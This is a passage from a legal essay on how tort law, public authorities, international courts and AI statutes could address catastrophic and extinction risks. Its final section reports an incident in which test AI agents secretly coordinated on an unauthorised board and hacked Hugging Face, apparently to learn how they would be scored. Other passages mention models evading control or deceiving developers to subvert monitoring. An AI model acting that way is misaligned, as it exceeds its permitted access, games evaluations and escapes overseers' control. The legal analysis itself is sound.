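| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $820 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $82 billion | $820 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | $8.2 billion | $82 million |

The last part of the formula matters when one system causes different kinds of harm. Suppose the system also overcharged some customers by a total of $30 million through a billing error. Fixing billing errors does little to prevent extinction, so EP might be 0.2 for the customers and 1 for the patients. The average EP, weighted by the size of each harm, would be 0.4. The patients suffered a quarter of the harm but would receive $5.1 trillion, or five-eighths of the total. The customers would share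 the remaining $3.1 trillion, so the developer would have more reason to prevent deception than billing errors.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but when he explains how a jury would estimate it, he uses the harm the system actually did. Suppose the system had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring the patients. If CT is measured by actual harm, the developer pays $8.2 trillion one time in ten, so it expects to pay $820 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. If CT is measured by expected harm, it is $1 million instead of $10 million, and each award is ten times larger. This corrects the deterrent in theory but makes the awards even harder to pay.

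### Due process and strangers to the case

American courts could not simply adopt the formula. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The developer in the near miss may well have been reckless, but most developers whose systems cause accidents will not have been. Weil also accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the limits that the Supreme Court derives from the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

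One limit is on the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court found a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages excessive. The award was against an insurer that had treated a customer badly, and the compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. With compensation of $100,000 per patient, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $900,000 per patient, or $90 million in all, which is about a ninety-thousandth of $8.2 trillion.

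The court lets judges compare punitive damages with the harm the claimant might have suffered as well as the actual harm. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on just $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant millions. But this helps Weil very little, because almost all of N is potential harm to people who are not parties to the case. Each patient's own share of the extinction risk was worth $1,000. Even if a court counted the full $10 million value of each patient's life, punitive damages of nine times that sum for all 100 patients would be only $9 billion.

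A second limit is that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), where a smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages from the company that made his cigarettes. The majority reasoned partly that a defendant cannot raise defences against people who are absent. The court did not decide whether $79.5 million was too much (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

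Juries may still consider the danger to others when they judge how badly the defendant behaved. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams: A Confusing Distinction* criticises the majority for drawing so fine a distinction, and four of the nine justices dissented. A developer could nevertheless rely on the distinction, because Weil's formula multiplies the award by the danger to 8.2 billion strangers rather than just treating that danger as evidence of bad conduct.

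Weil hopes that a statute would give companies the fair warning that due process requires. Such warning would meet part of the objection in *State Farm*, but the strangers would still not be parties to the case. A legislature could avoid this problem by having the state collect the money as a penalty for creating the risk. Weil's suggestion of putting some of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety is a step in this direction. But such a penalty would not require an injured patient, and it would no longer be tort law.

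### Uncertain risks and empty pockets

The table also shows how much N depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Five of the ten experts imagined earlier put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million. A jury that believed those five would set N at $8.2 billion, while a jury that used the average of all ten estimates would set it at about $166 trillion.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. He argues elsewhere that juries do not need to be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. The first reply is fair, but even unbiased juries would deter too little because developers can go bankrupt. An award ten times too low saves the developer a great deal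 of money, while one ten times too high may cost it nothing extra, because the correct award would already have bankrupted it.

Insolvency limits the proposal more than the choice of numbers does. A company with $100 billion can pay damages of N only if the risk of extinction is below about 1 in 820,000. Above that level, extra risk does not increase what the company can lose, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. He proposes compulsory insurance, but no insurer could cover $8.2 trillion, and some states, including New York and California, do not allow insurance for punitive damages. Requiring full cover would in effect ban any system with a risk as high as that in the near miss. Many people would welcome that result, but the legislature could achieve it more directly by requiring a licence.

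*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that punitive damages would send developers a clear enough signal and prefers that the government act as insurer of last resort, charging premiums that match each developer's risk. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would follow the law on nuclear power, with strict liability up to a cap and compulsory insurance. It sets the cap well above what the company could otherwise pay, so that it does not make the company less careful. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. Government premiums have one clear advantage over his scheme, because the developer pays before anything goes wrong.

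### Catastrophes without a smaller accident

Weil's scheme depends on developers thinking that their systems could cause an accident serious enough for someone to sue, but small enough that a court would still exist to hear the case. Few such accidents need to happen, or strictly any, because the expectation of having to pay changes developers' behaviour. But if developers and their insurers are confident that a system will either work or kill everyone, they have no reason to fear punitive damages. Weil acknowledges this and says that such dangers would need other policies.

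A capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, and a developer might train away small failures without removing their cause. Under the formula, halving the number of small accidents does not reduce total punitive damages, because the remaining claimants receive larger shares. Eliminating the accidents reduces punitive damages to zero, even if the risk of extinction is unchanged. Developers would therefore have the strongest incentive to suppress the failures that might have revealed the danger.

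Unlike the clinical trial that Weil calls a near miss, the near miss among the four test cases has no patient to bring a claim, so the developer pays nothing.

### A price without a claim

The same 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction thus costs the developer $8.2 trillion if 100 patients fall ill and nothing if they don't. That difference is hard to explain if the law is responding to the danger to humankind. The harm the law recognises in Weil's scheme is the patient's illness, and the danger to everyone else only increases the award. Each patient would receive $82 billion, almost all of it for a risk to other people, who would receive nothing.

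Weil would probably not mind who gets the money, because he sees deterrence as the main purpose of liability for private companies and compensation as a welcome by-product, and deterrence doesn't depend on who is paid. A verdict against the developer would also require the jury to find, in public and on evidence, that it had put 8.2 billion lives at risk. That finding would condemn the act more clearly than most regulatory fines do.

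The method only works for harms that can be valued in money. Weil lists political disinformation and election interference among the harms that tort law cannot handle, and the loss of self-government would be even harder to value. In Al Mahdi's case, the International Criminal Court recognised a harm to the international community but would not put a monetary value on it.

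## When states and public authorities may act on behalf of everyone

A public authority can often bring a case that a private claimant would lose, because it does not need to have been injured itself. It can also avoid putting a monetary value on the harm by asking a court to stop the activity or by seeking a fine. National laws allow this in several ways, and since 1970 states have gradually gained a similar right to bring complaints against one another.

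### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to use a highway or breathe clean air. Unlike a private claimant, an attorney general or a city's lawyer does not have to show damage different from everyone else's. These officials normally ask for abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

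Ten Californian cities and counties used this power against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous to children. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeal court upheld an order that three companies pay to deal with the paint in houses built before 1951. The authorities did not have to name a poisoned child or show which company's paint was on which wall, since the money was for preventing future injuries.

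The same approach would work for the untraceable deaths while the substance remains in the environment. A court could order the company to clean up the substance without linking it to any particular death. Public nuisance can also cover a danger that has hurt nobody. In 1857, English judges upheld the conviction of two men who had kept a large stock of inflammable spirit in a London warehouse, although it had not caught fire.

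American courts have recently narrowed public nuisance, mostly in cases about opioid painkillers. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. Its reasons included that a manufacturer cannot control a product it has already sold, and that many private injuries do not add up to an interference with a public right. Three years later, Ohio's highest court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims of this kind, which undermined a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

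The point about control would not help a developer who runs the dangerous activity in its own laboratory. The other point might, because the developer could argue that a danger to eight billion people is eight billion private dangers. That argument seems weak, since the spirit in the London warehouse also threatened individuals. Regulation may be a greater obstacle. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states sued five power companies over greenhouse gases. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had displaced the federal nuisance claim by giving the Environmental Protection Agency power over those emissions, whether or not the agency used it.

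### The state as guardian and trustee

American states can also sue as *parens patriae*, or parent of the country, to protect the health and welfare of their residents. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), fumes from copper smelters just across the border were killing trees and crops in Georgia. The state owned very little of the affected land, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it had an interest of its own in "all the earth and air within its domain" and agreed to grant an injunction.

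This solves the problem of standing but not causation. A year earlier, the same court had rejected Missouri's claim that Chicago's sewage was causing typhoid in St. Louis. Deaths from the disease had risen after Chicago opened a canal that carried its sewage towards the Mississippi. But experts disagreed about whether the bacteria could survive the journey, and other towns, including some in Missouri, also discharged sewage into the rivers. Missouri lost because it could not prove that Chicago's sewage had caused the typhoid, and the families in the case of the untraceable deaths would lose for much the same reason.

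Under the public trust doctrine, a government holds certain resources for the benefit of the public and may not simply give them away. The doctrine traditionally covers navigable waters and the land beneath them. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railway company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's waterfront, but it repealed the grant four years later. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the repeal, reasoning that a legislature can no more abandon such a trust than it can abandon its power to govern and keep the peace.

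That comparison could also apply to the loss of self-government. If a legislature permanently handed its powers to a machine, a court could hold that it had tried to give away something it only held for others. But American courts have mostly confined the public trust doctrine to natural resources, and it binds one government for the benefit of its own public. The young plaintiffs in *Juliana* wanted to extend it to the atmosphere, but they lost on other grounds.

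### Penalties for creating a risk

Regulators often have to prove less than anyone else who acts on the public's behalf. In 1993 the trustees of the Science Museum in London appealed against a conviction for failing to control the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which inspectors had found in the museum's cooling system. The trustees argued that nobody had shown that the bacteria escaped into air that people could breathe. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the statute required employers to avoid exposing the public to "risks", so far as reasonably practicable, and the judges held that a risk is a possibility of danger.

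The near miss fits this offence closely, provided the danger is real and not fanciful, as later cases require. In its 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly 1-in-10,000 risk of death as the most that members of the public should have to bear for the wider good of society. It suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The Executive did not write the guidance with extinction in mind, but if the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills eight billion people should happen no more than once in 800 billion years. A developer who ran a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone in a single year would be taking a risk 80 million times that limit.

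Such offences are weak because they treat the near miss like any other breach of workplace safety. A company faces an unlimited fine, and an individual faces at most two years in prison. The agency also has no power over a laboratory in another country, so the agency's government would have to raise the matter with that country.

### Duties owed to the international community

For a long time, a state could complain only about wrongs to itself. Ethiopia and Liberia asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, to rule on South Africa's conduct in what is now Namibia, including apartheid. In 1966 the court rejected their case, by its president's casting vote, on the ground that neither country had a legal interest of its own in how South Africa treated the territory's people. It added that international law did not recognise an actio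 popularis, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest.

Four years later the court took a different view in *Barcelona Traction*, a dispute over Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that operated in Spain. It distinguished what a state owes to another state from what it owes to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call the latter obligations erga omnes ("towards everyone"), and all states have a legal interest in seeing them respected. The judgment's examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. Belgium lost, and the judges did not need this passage to decide its claim, but later courts have built on it.

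The International Law Commission turned the idea into rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

| | Injured state (Article 42) | Any other state (Article 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A state to which the wrongdoer owed the duty individually; or, where the duty is shared, a state that the breach specially affects, or every state bound by the duty if the breach radically changes their position | A member of a group whose collective interest the duty protects; or any state, if the duty is towards the international community as a whole |
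| An end to the breach and guarantees against repetition | Yes | Yes |
| Reparation | For itself | Only for the injured state or the beneficiaries of the duty |
| Countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty | Yes, within limits | The articles leave this open |

The case of a breach that changes every state's position could be important for extinction risks. The Commission had in mind treaties such as disarmament agreements, in which each party complies only because the others do. If states agreed not to build a certain kind of pathogen and one of them built it, every other party would count as injured, even if nobody had fallen ill. Each could then respond in its own right, without claiming to act for humankind.

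Without such a treaty, a state worried about the near miss would have to rely on Article 48. *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) shows how such a claim works. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, had lived in Senegal since 1990 without standing trial for torture. Belgium argued that the UN Convention against Torture required Senegal to prosecute or extradite him. The court did not decide whether Belgium had any special connection with the case, because Belgium belonged to the convention and every member may ask another to stop breaching it. Lawyers call duties owed to all parties to a treaty *erga omnes partes*. The court ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without delay if it did not extradite Habré, and in 2016 a special court in Dakar convicted him.

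### The Gambia's claim for the Rohingya

The Gambia went further by seeking reparation for people who were not its citizens. In November 2019 it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, in West Africa, was not affected, whereas Bangladesh had taken in most of the refugees. The ICJ (2022) held that a state needs no special interest to invoke a duty it shares with all parties to the Genocide Convention. It also held that the victims' nationality does not matter and that other parties could still invoke the duty even though Bangladesh bore the burden of the refugees.

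On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had found a state responsible for committing that crime. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges ordered Myanmar to allow the Rohingya to return safely, to help reunite displaced families and to pay compensation where it cannot restore what they lost. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) adds that Myanmar has two years to report on the steps it has taken and to propose compensation. The court left the amount to be settled later.

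Myanmar had argued that an uninjured state could not obtain such remedies. Its argument was reasonable, because the Commission itself had admitted that this part of Article 48 involved some "progressive development", meaning that the Commission was partly proposing new law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) describes earlier state practice as scarce to non-existent, and the judgment as the first to order reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The court did not grant The Gambia's further request for citizenship for all Rohingya, which it considered beyond the scope of what was appropriate.

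Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that the remedies are meant to benefit both the protected group and its individual members. A court can therefore treat a group as a beneficiary even though the group has no government and did not bring the case. Like the association in the Swiss climate case, The Gambia could bring a case over harm it had not suffered. The Rohingya are still much easier to compensate than humankind, because a treaty protects them, the dead and displaced are real people, and many survivors can say what they lost.

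A near miss leaves nothing to repair, so a state could ask only for the other two remedies, an end to the dangerous activity and guarantees that it would not resume. These are also the remedies it would most want. In its climate opinion, discussed below, the ICJ confirmed that the duty to end a breach and not repeat it applies "irrespective of the existence of harm". Any state could likewise object to the delayed harm now, if the duty exists. The state responsible will probably outlast both the people who made the decision and the company that carried it out.

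### What courts have said about humankind and future generations

Judges speak most freely about humankind in advisory opinions, which answer a legal question from a body such as the UN General Assembly. These opinions are not binding, but they may describe duties that already bind states, so readers need to separate those duties from the language around them.

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In their 1996 opinion, the judges wrote that such weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, and that the environment includes the health of "generations unborn". They found no specific treaty or customary ban on the weapons. They concluded, on the president's casting vote, that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but despite this danger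 they left open whether it would be lawful in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. The judges took future generations into account when describing the danger, but their opinion did not give anyone a legal claim on that basis.

All fourteen judges agreed that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. This was the most definite duty in the opinion, but states have not fulfilled it in the thirty years since.

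The ICJ's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) answers the General Assembly's questions about what states must do to protect the climate "for present and future generations", and what follows if they cause significant harm. The court called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*), but that phrase creates no duty. Intergenerational equity, the idea that each generation should treat later ones fairly, doesn't create one either; the court used it as a guide to interpreting other rules.

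Every state, including those outside the climate treaties, has a binding customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The ICJ held that this duty is owed erga omnes, meaning to the international community as a whole, because all states have a common interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. The court has not said the same about protecting humankind from extinction by other means. But if states have a common interest in the atmosphere, it would be strange for them to have none in human survival.

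The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used bolder language than the ICJ in its own climate opinion, OC-32/25, published three weeks earlier. It recognised a right to a healthy climate as part of the right to a healthy environment, whose collective side protects present and future generations. A majority of the judges also declared that international law absolutely prohibits human conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends. They treated this prohibition as *jus cogens*, the small class of rules that no treaty can override, such as the bans on genocide and slavery.

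If other courts accepted that prohibition, it would come closer than any existing rule to forbidding the delayed harm. So far it is the view of one regional court, whose judges were divided. The ICJ could have endorsed it three weeks later but relied on the ordinary duty of prevention. States in the Inter-American system have good reason to take the opinion seriously, because the same court may later judge them. But the opinion is weak evidence of what China or the United States must do.

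In its advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that a state without an injury may demand reparation for the beneficiaries of a duty. Sixteen months later, it applied that rule in a binding judgment against Myanmar. A state could now try the same in a climate case, but it would have to prove that the breach caused particular damage, since the court refused to presume causation even for climate change.

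### Consent to jurisdiction

A state may have a legal interest in a dispute without having a court to take it to. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, explains that only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and that the court's power to hear the case against Myanmar came from a treaty both sides had ratified. That treaty, the Genocide Convention, allows any party to take a dispute with another party to the ICJ unless the other has opted out, as China and the United States have. No treaty gives states a similar right to bring a case over the endangerment of humankind.

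In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons after the Second World War, filed claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had ignored their duty to negotiate disarmament. Six of them had not accepted the court's jurisdiction and did not agree to take part. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it, but in 2016 the judges dismissed those cases too, because the Marshall Islands had not shown that a dispute existed when it sued. The judges were evenly split in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

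The ICJ cannot judge a state's conduct without that state's consent, however important the duty at stake. In 1995 it refused to decide Portugal's case against Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. The court agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination is valid against everyone, but deciding the case would have required it to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. Any state may therefore object if another destroys a people's self-determination, but the state responsible can usually avoid a ruling by withholding consent.

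Even a state that wins has limited means of enforcement. It can ask the UN Security Council to act on a judgment, but Human Rights Watch points out that the council has never used that power. Proceedings are also slow. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, though the court issued binding interim orders about ten weeks after receiving the claim. For a catastrophe that has not happened yet, these interim orders would matter more than the judgment. Myanmar did not fully obey the orders, and the court found that it had failed to preserve evidence.

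### Private developers and due diligence

In the near miss, the developer may be a private company, and a state is not normally responsible for what a company does. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica but did not attribute their acts to Serbia. Serbia had given them money and equipment, but it would have had to direct or control the operation for their acts to be attributed to it. The court held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to cooperate in punishing it. A government that merely lets a laboratory operate is even further from directing its work.

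The climate opinion largely avoids this problem. The ICJ held that a state must regulate private actors, so a state can be responsible for failing to regulate a company even if the company's acts are not attributed to the state. Some scholars argue that the same reasoning already obliges states to regulate advanced AI.

The standard is due diligence. A state must take the measures in its power to prevent significant harm, and the demands are stricter for riskier activities and more capable states. The court considers both the probability and the severity of the harm, which helps with the near miss. A separate set of articles on harm across borders, which the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, also helps because it defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. However, a state does not break the duty merely because a disaster occurs. A government that studied the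 1-in-10,000 risk carefully, consulted its neighbours and imposed every safeguard it could might have complied, even if everyone then died.

It is less clear whether a careless government breaches the duty when no harm follows. In the Srebrenica case, the court held that a state violates the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. In the climate opinion, it wrote that a state can be responsible "whether the act causes harm or not", and described a lack of diligence as the wrongful act. That suggests a near miss could be a breach. But climate change had already done a great deal of damage, so the judges did not have to consider a danger that never materialised. A claimant would have a stronger case under procedural duties. The court gave failure to assess an activity's environmental impact as an example of a breach in itself, so a state that let a developer proceed without an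 assessment could be at fault as soon as the project began.

### When states disagree about humankind's interests

The Rohingya did not elect The Gambia to represent them, although its delegation included several Rohingya activists, according to the list of representatives in the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). In *Repairing a Genocide*, Moffett (2026) sees the reparation order as a step towards freeing individuals from dependence on their own state. That is true of their rights, but the Rohingya still depended on another state to bring the case. A state acting for humankind could not consult everyone, and it could not consult future generations at all.

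Suppose an island state begins spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere because rising seas will otherwise submerge it. One government asks the ICJ to stop the spraying, arguing that a sudden interruption could endanger humankind. Another says that humankind will be in greater danger if the spraying stops. Both may be sincere, and Article 48 gives neither priority. It does not require the claimant to show that most states, or even most people, agree with it.

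The court can decide only whether the island has broken a duty, such as the duty to assess the danger and consult the states it may affect. It cannot decide which government better represents humankind. This limit is sensible because a claimant has to point to a rule and cannot win simply by invoking humanity, which reduces the danger Schmitt described. A judgment also binds only the parties, so if one government argues badly and loses, another can still bring a better case against the same state.

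States have appointed a representative for humankind on the deep seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea vests the seabed's mineral resources in "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority acts. The Authority can grant contracts, set conditions and share out benefits, and its member states vote on its decisions. An agency with similar powers over dangerous technologies would settle who speaks for humankind better than Article 48 does, because governments would have to resolve their disagreements before anyone acted. But the United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 its president ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining the seabed in international waters, outside the Authority's system.

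## How the law on advanced AI defines and punishes catastrophe

No international agency licenses advanced AI, but a few legislatures have begun to regulate its largest dangers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its wording. Lawmakers quoted by Capitol News Illinois (2026) estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many of the same companies but regulates them differently. Under all four laws, a public authority can act before anyone is hurt and without naming a victim. But the three American laws do not forbid a developer from taking a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone.

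### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's law, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

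- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost identical definitions. The threshold of 50 victims is arbitrary. An earlier version of the California bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, required more than 100.

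These numbers measure the size of a danger, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that nobody knows who the 51 people would be, or that they are all still healthy. The definition also doesn't set a date by which the deaths must occur or say whether the people must already be alive, so it might cover some delayed harms. It fits the untraceable deaths less well, because a court would have to treat decades of slow poisoning as a "single incident".

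If the danger in the near miss came from an AI system that might escape its developer's control, the only doubt would be whether a 1-in-10,000 risk is "material". The legislatures gave no figure, so a developer could argue that such a small chance is immaterial, but that is hard to accept when the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. The definition sets a minimum level of harm but no higher grades, so a risk of killing 51 people and a risk of killing everyone fall into the same category.

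The European Union's *AI Act* uses the term "systemic risk" and defines it without counting victims. Such a risk comes from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

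This definition can include harms that nobody can measure in deaths or dollars. But it is much less certain, and it leaves developers to judge first which risks their models pose.

### What a developer can be penalised for

California places the most demanding duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

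| Law | Harm that counts | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can the public sue for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, make no false statements | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | Much the same | Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | No |
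| Illinois SB 315, from 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The same | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General | As in New York | No |
| EU AI Act | Significant harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no minimum number | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

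A developer breaches the American laws if it hides the danger or departs from its own plan. Suppose the developer in the near miss publishes a framework that accepts any risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000. It then assesses its new model, finds a risk of 1 in 10,000, publishes that result and releases the model. It appears to have done everything the California law requires.

New York came closer to forbidding the risk itself. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million.

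California's $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company it can apply to, although the state can seek it for each violation. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers. A start-up with no revenue that trains an equally powerful model must report incidents, but these clauses do not penalise it for failing to do so. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to legislate again.

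Another weakness is that the state may not find out about a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Illinois addresses this by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028, and is the only one of the three states to do so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor has to check whether the company follows its framework and meets its publication duties, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

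People who suffer an actual injury can still bring an ordinary tort claim, because California and New York both preserve rights under other laws. California also creates a new claim for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, they may report it to the authorities, and they can sue if the company retaliates. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order protecting such an employee must consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from speaking up. The law creates no claim for the people in danger.

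The AI Act comes closer to regulating the danger, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The European Commission, which has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The penalty provisions in California and New York do not include this power. However, the Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market. If a model escaped from a laboratory at that stage, the American laws might apply even though the AI Act did not.

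### A takeover without casualties

Permanently taking political power away from everyone does not in itself meet the threshold in California, New York or Illinois, because only deaths, serious injuries and property damage count. California's list of covered conduct includes an AI system evading its developer's control. But even if such a system quietly came to direct every government, it would not meet the threshold unless it also threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

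A takeover would often pass one of those thresholds, since seizing control of banks or power grids could easily cause a billion dollars of damage. But the law would then apply because of the damage, not because of the loss of self-government. If a small group took over with the help of an obedient system, the system would not have evaded anyone's control. The three states also exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which might matter if the people taking control had first changed the law.

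The European definition fits this case much better, because permanent loss of self-government harms fundamental rights and society as a whole. Recital 110, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, also mentions negative effects on "democratic processes", though a recital only helps to interpret the binding articles. A code of practice published in July 2025, which companies may follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control over models and harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess.

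The definition does not distinguish permanent losses from temporary ones. A disinformation campaign that spoils one election and an arrangement that ends elections forever both count as negative effects on democratic processes. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach when setting a fine, so it could take the difference into account, but only while it still had the power to impose one.

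### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

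An independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test would be scored.

Hugging Face was an obvious victim and could have sued for its own losses. A claim under the federal computer crime statute would be difficult because the statute requires intentional access, and OpenAI's staff do not seem to have intended the attack. A negligence claim would not require intent, but American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss. No such lawsuit seems to have become public by early October. Even a successful claim would have compensated the company only for its own losses, not for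 the danger that a larger group of agents might one day do something much worse.

Official inquiries could have a wider scope. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Senators can use such an inquiry to examine whether a company's agents endanger the public, but they cannot use it to impose a penalty. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so it was not a response to it.

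The California law was already in force, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A secret message board might qualify. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but a test of hacking ability may not be designed to elicit deception.

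If the attack did qualify and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, OpenAI had to notify California within 15 days, by 4 August. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares this limit with the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow from January 2027, which would have made the deadline 23 July. California might never tell the public whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries once a year.

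California's Attorney General could also seek a penalty if OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety framework. That would be the most direct legal response to the wider danger, since it would not depend on Hugging Face's losses. But the case would be about whether OpenAI had kept its published commitments, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

The most direct responses to the wider danger came from outside the courts. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Neither organisation had the power to compel OpenAI, which could decide for itself when to resume.

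### The right to life and the precautionary principle

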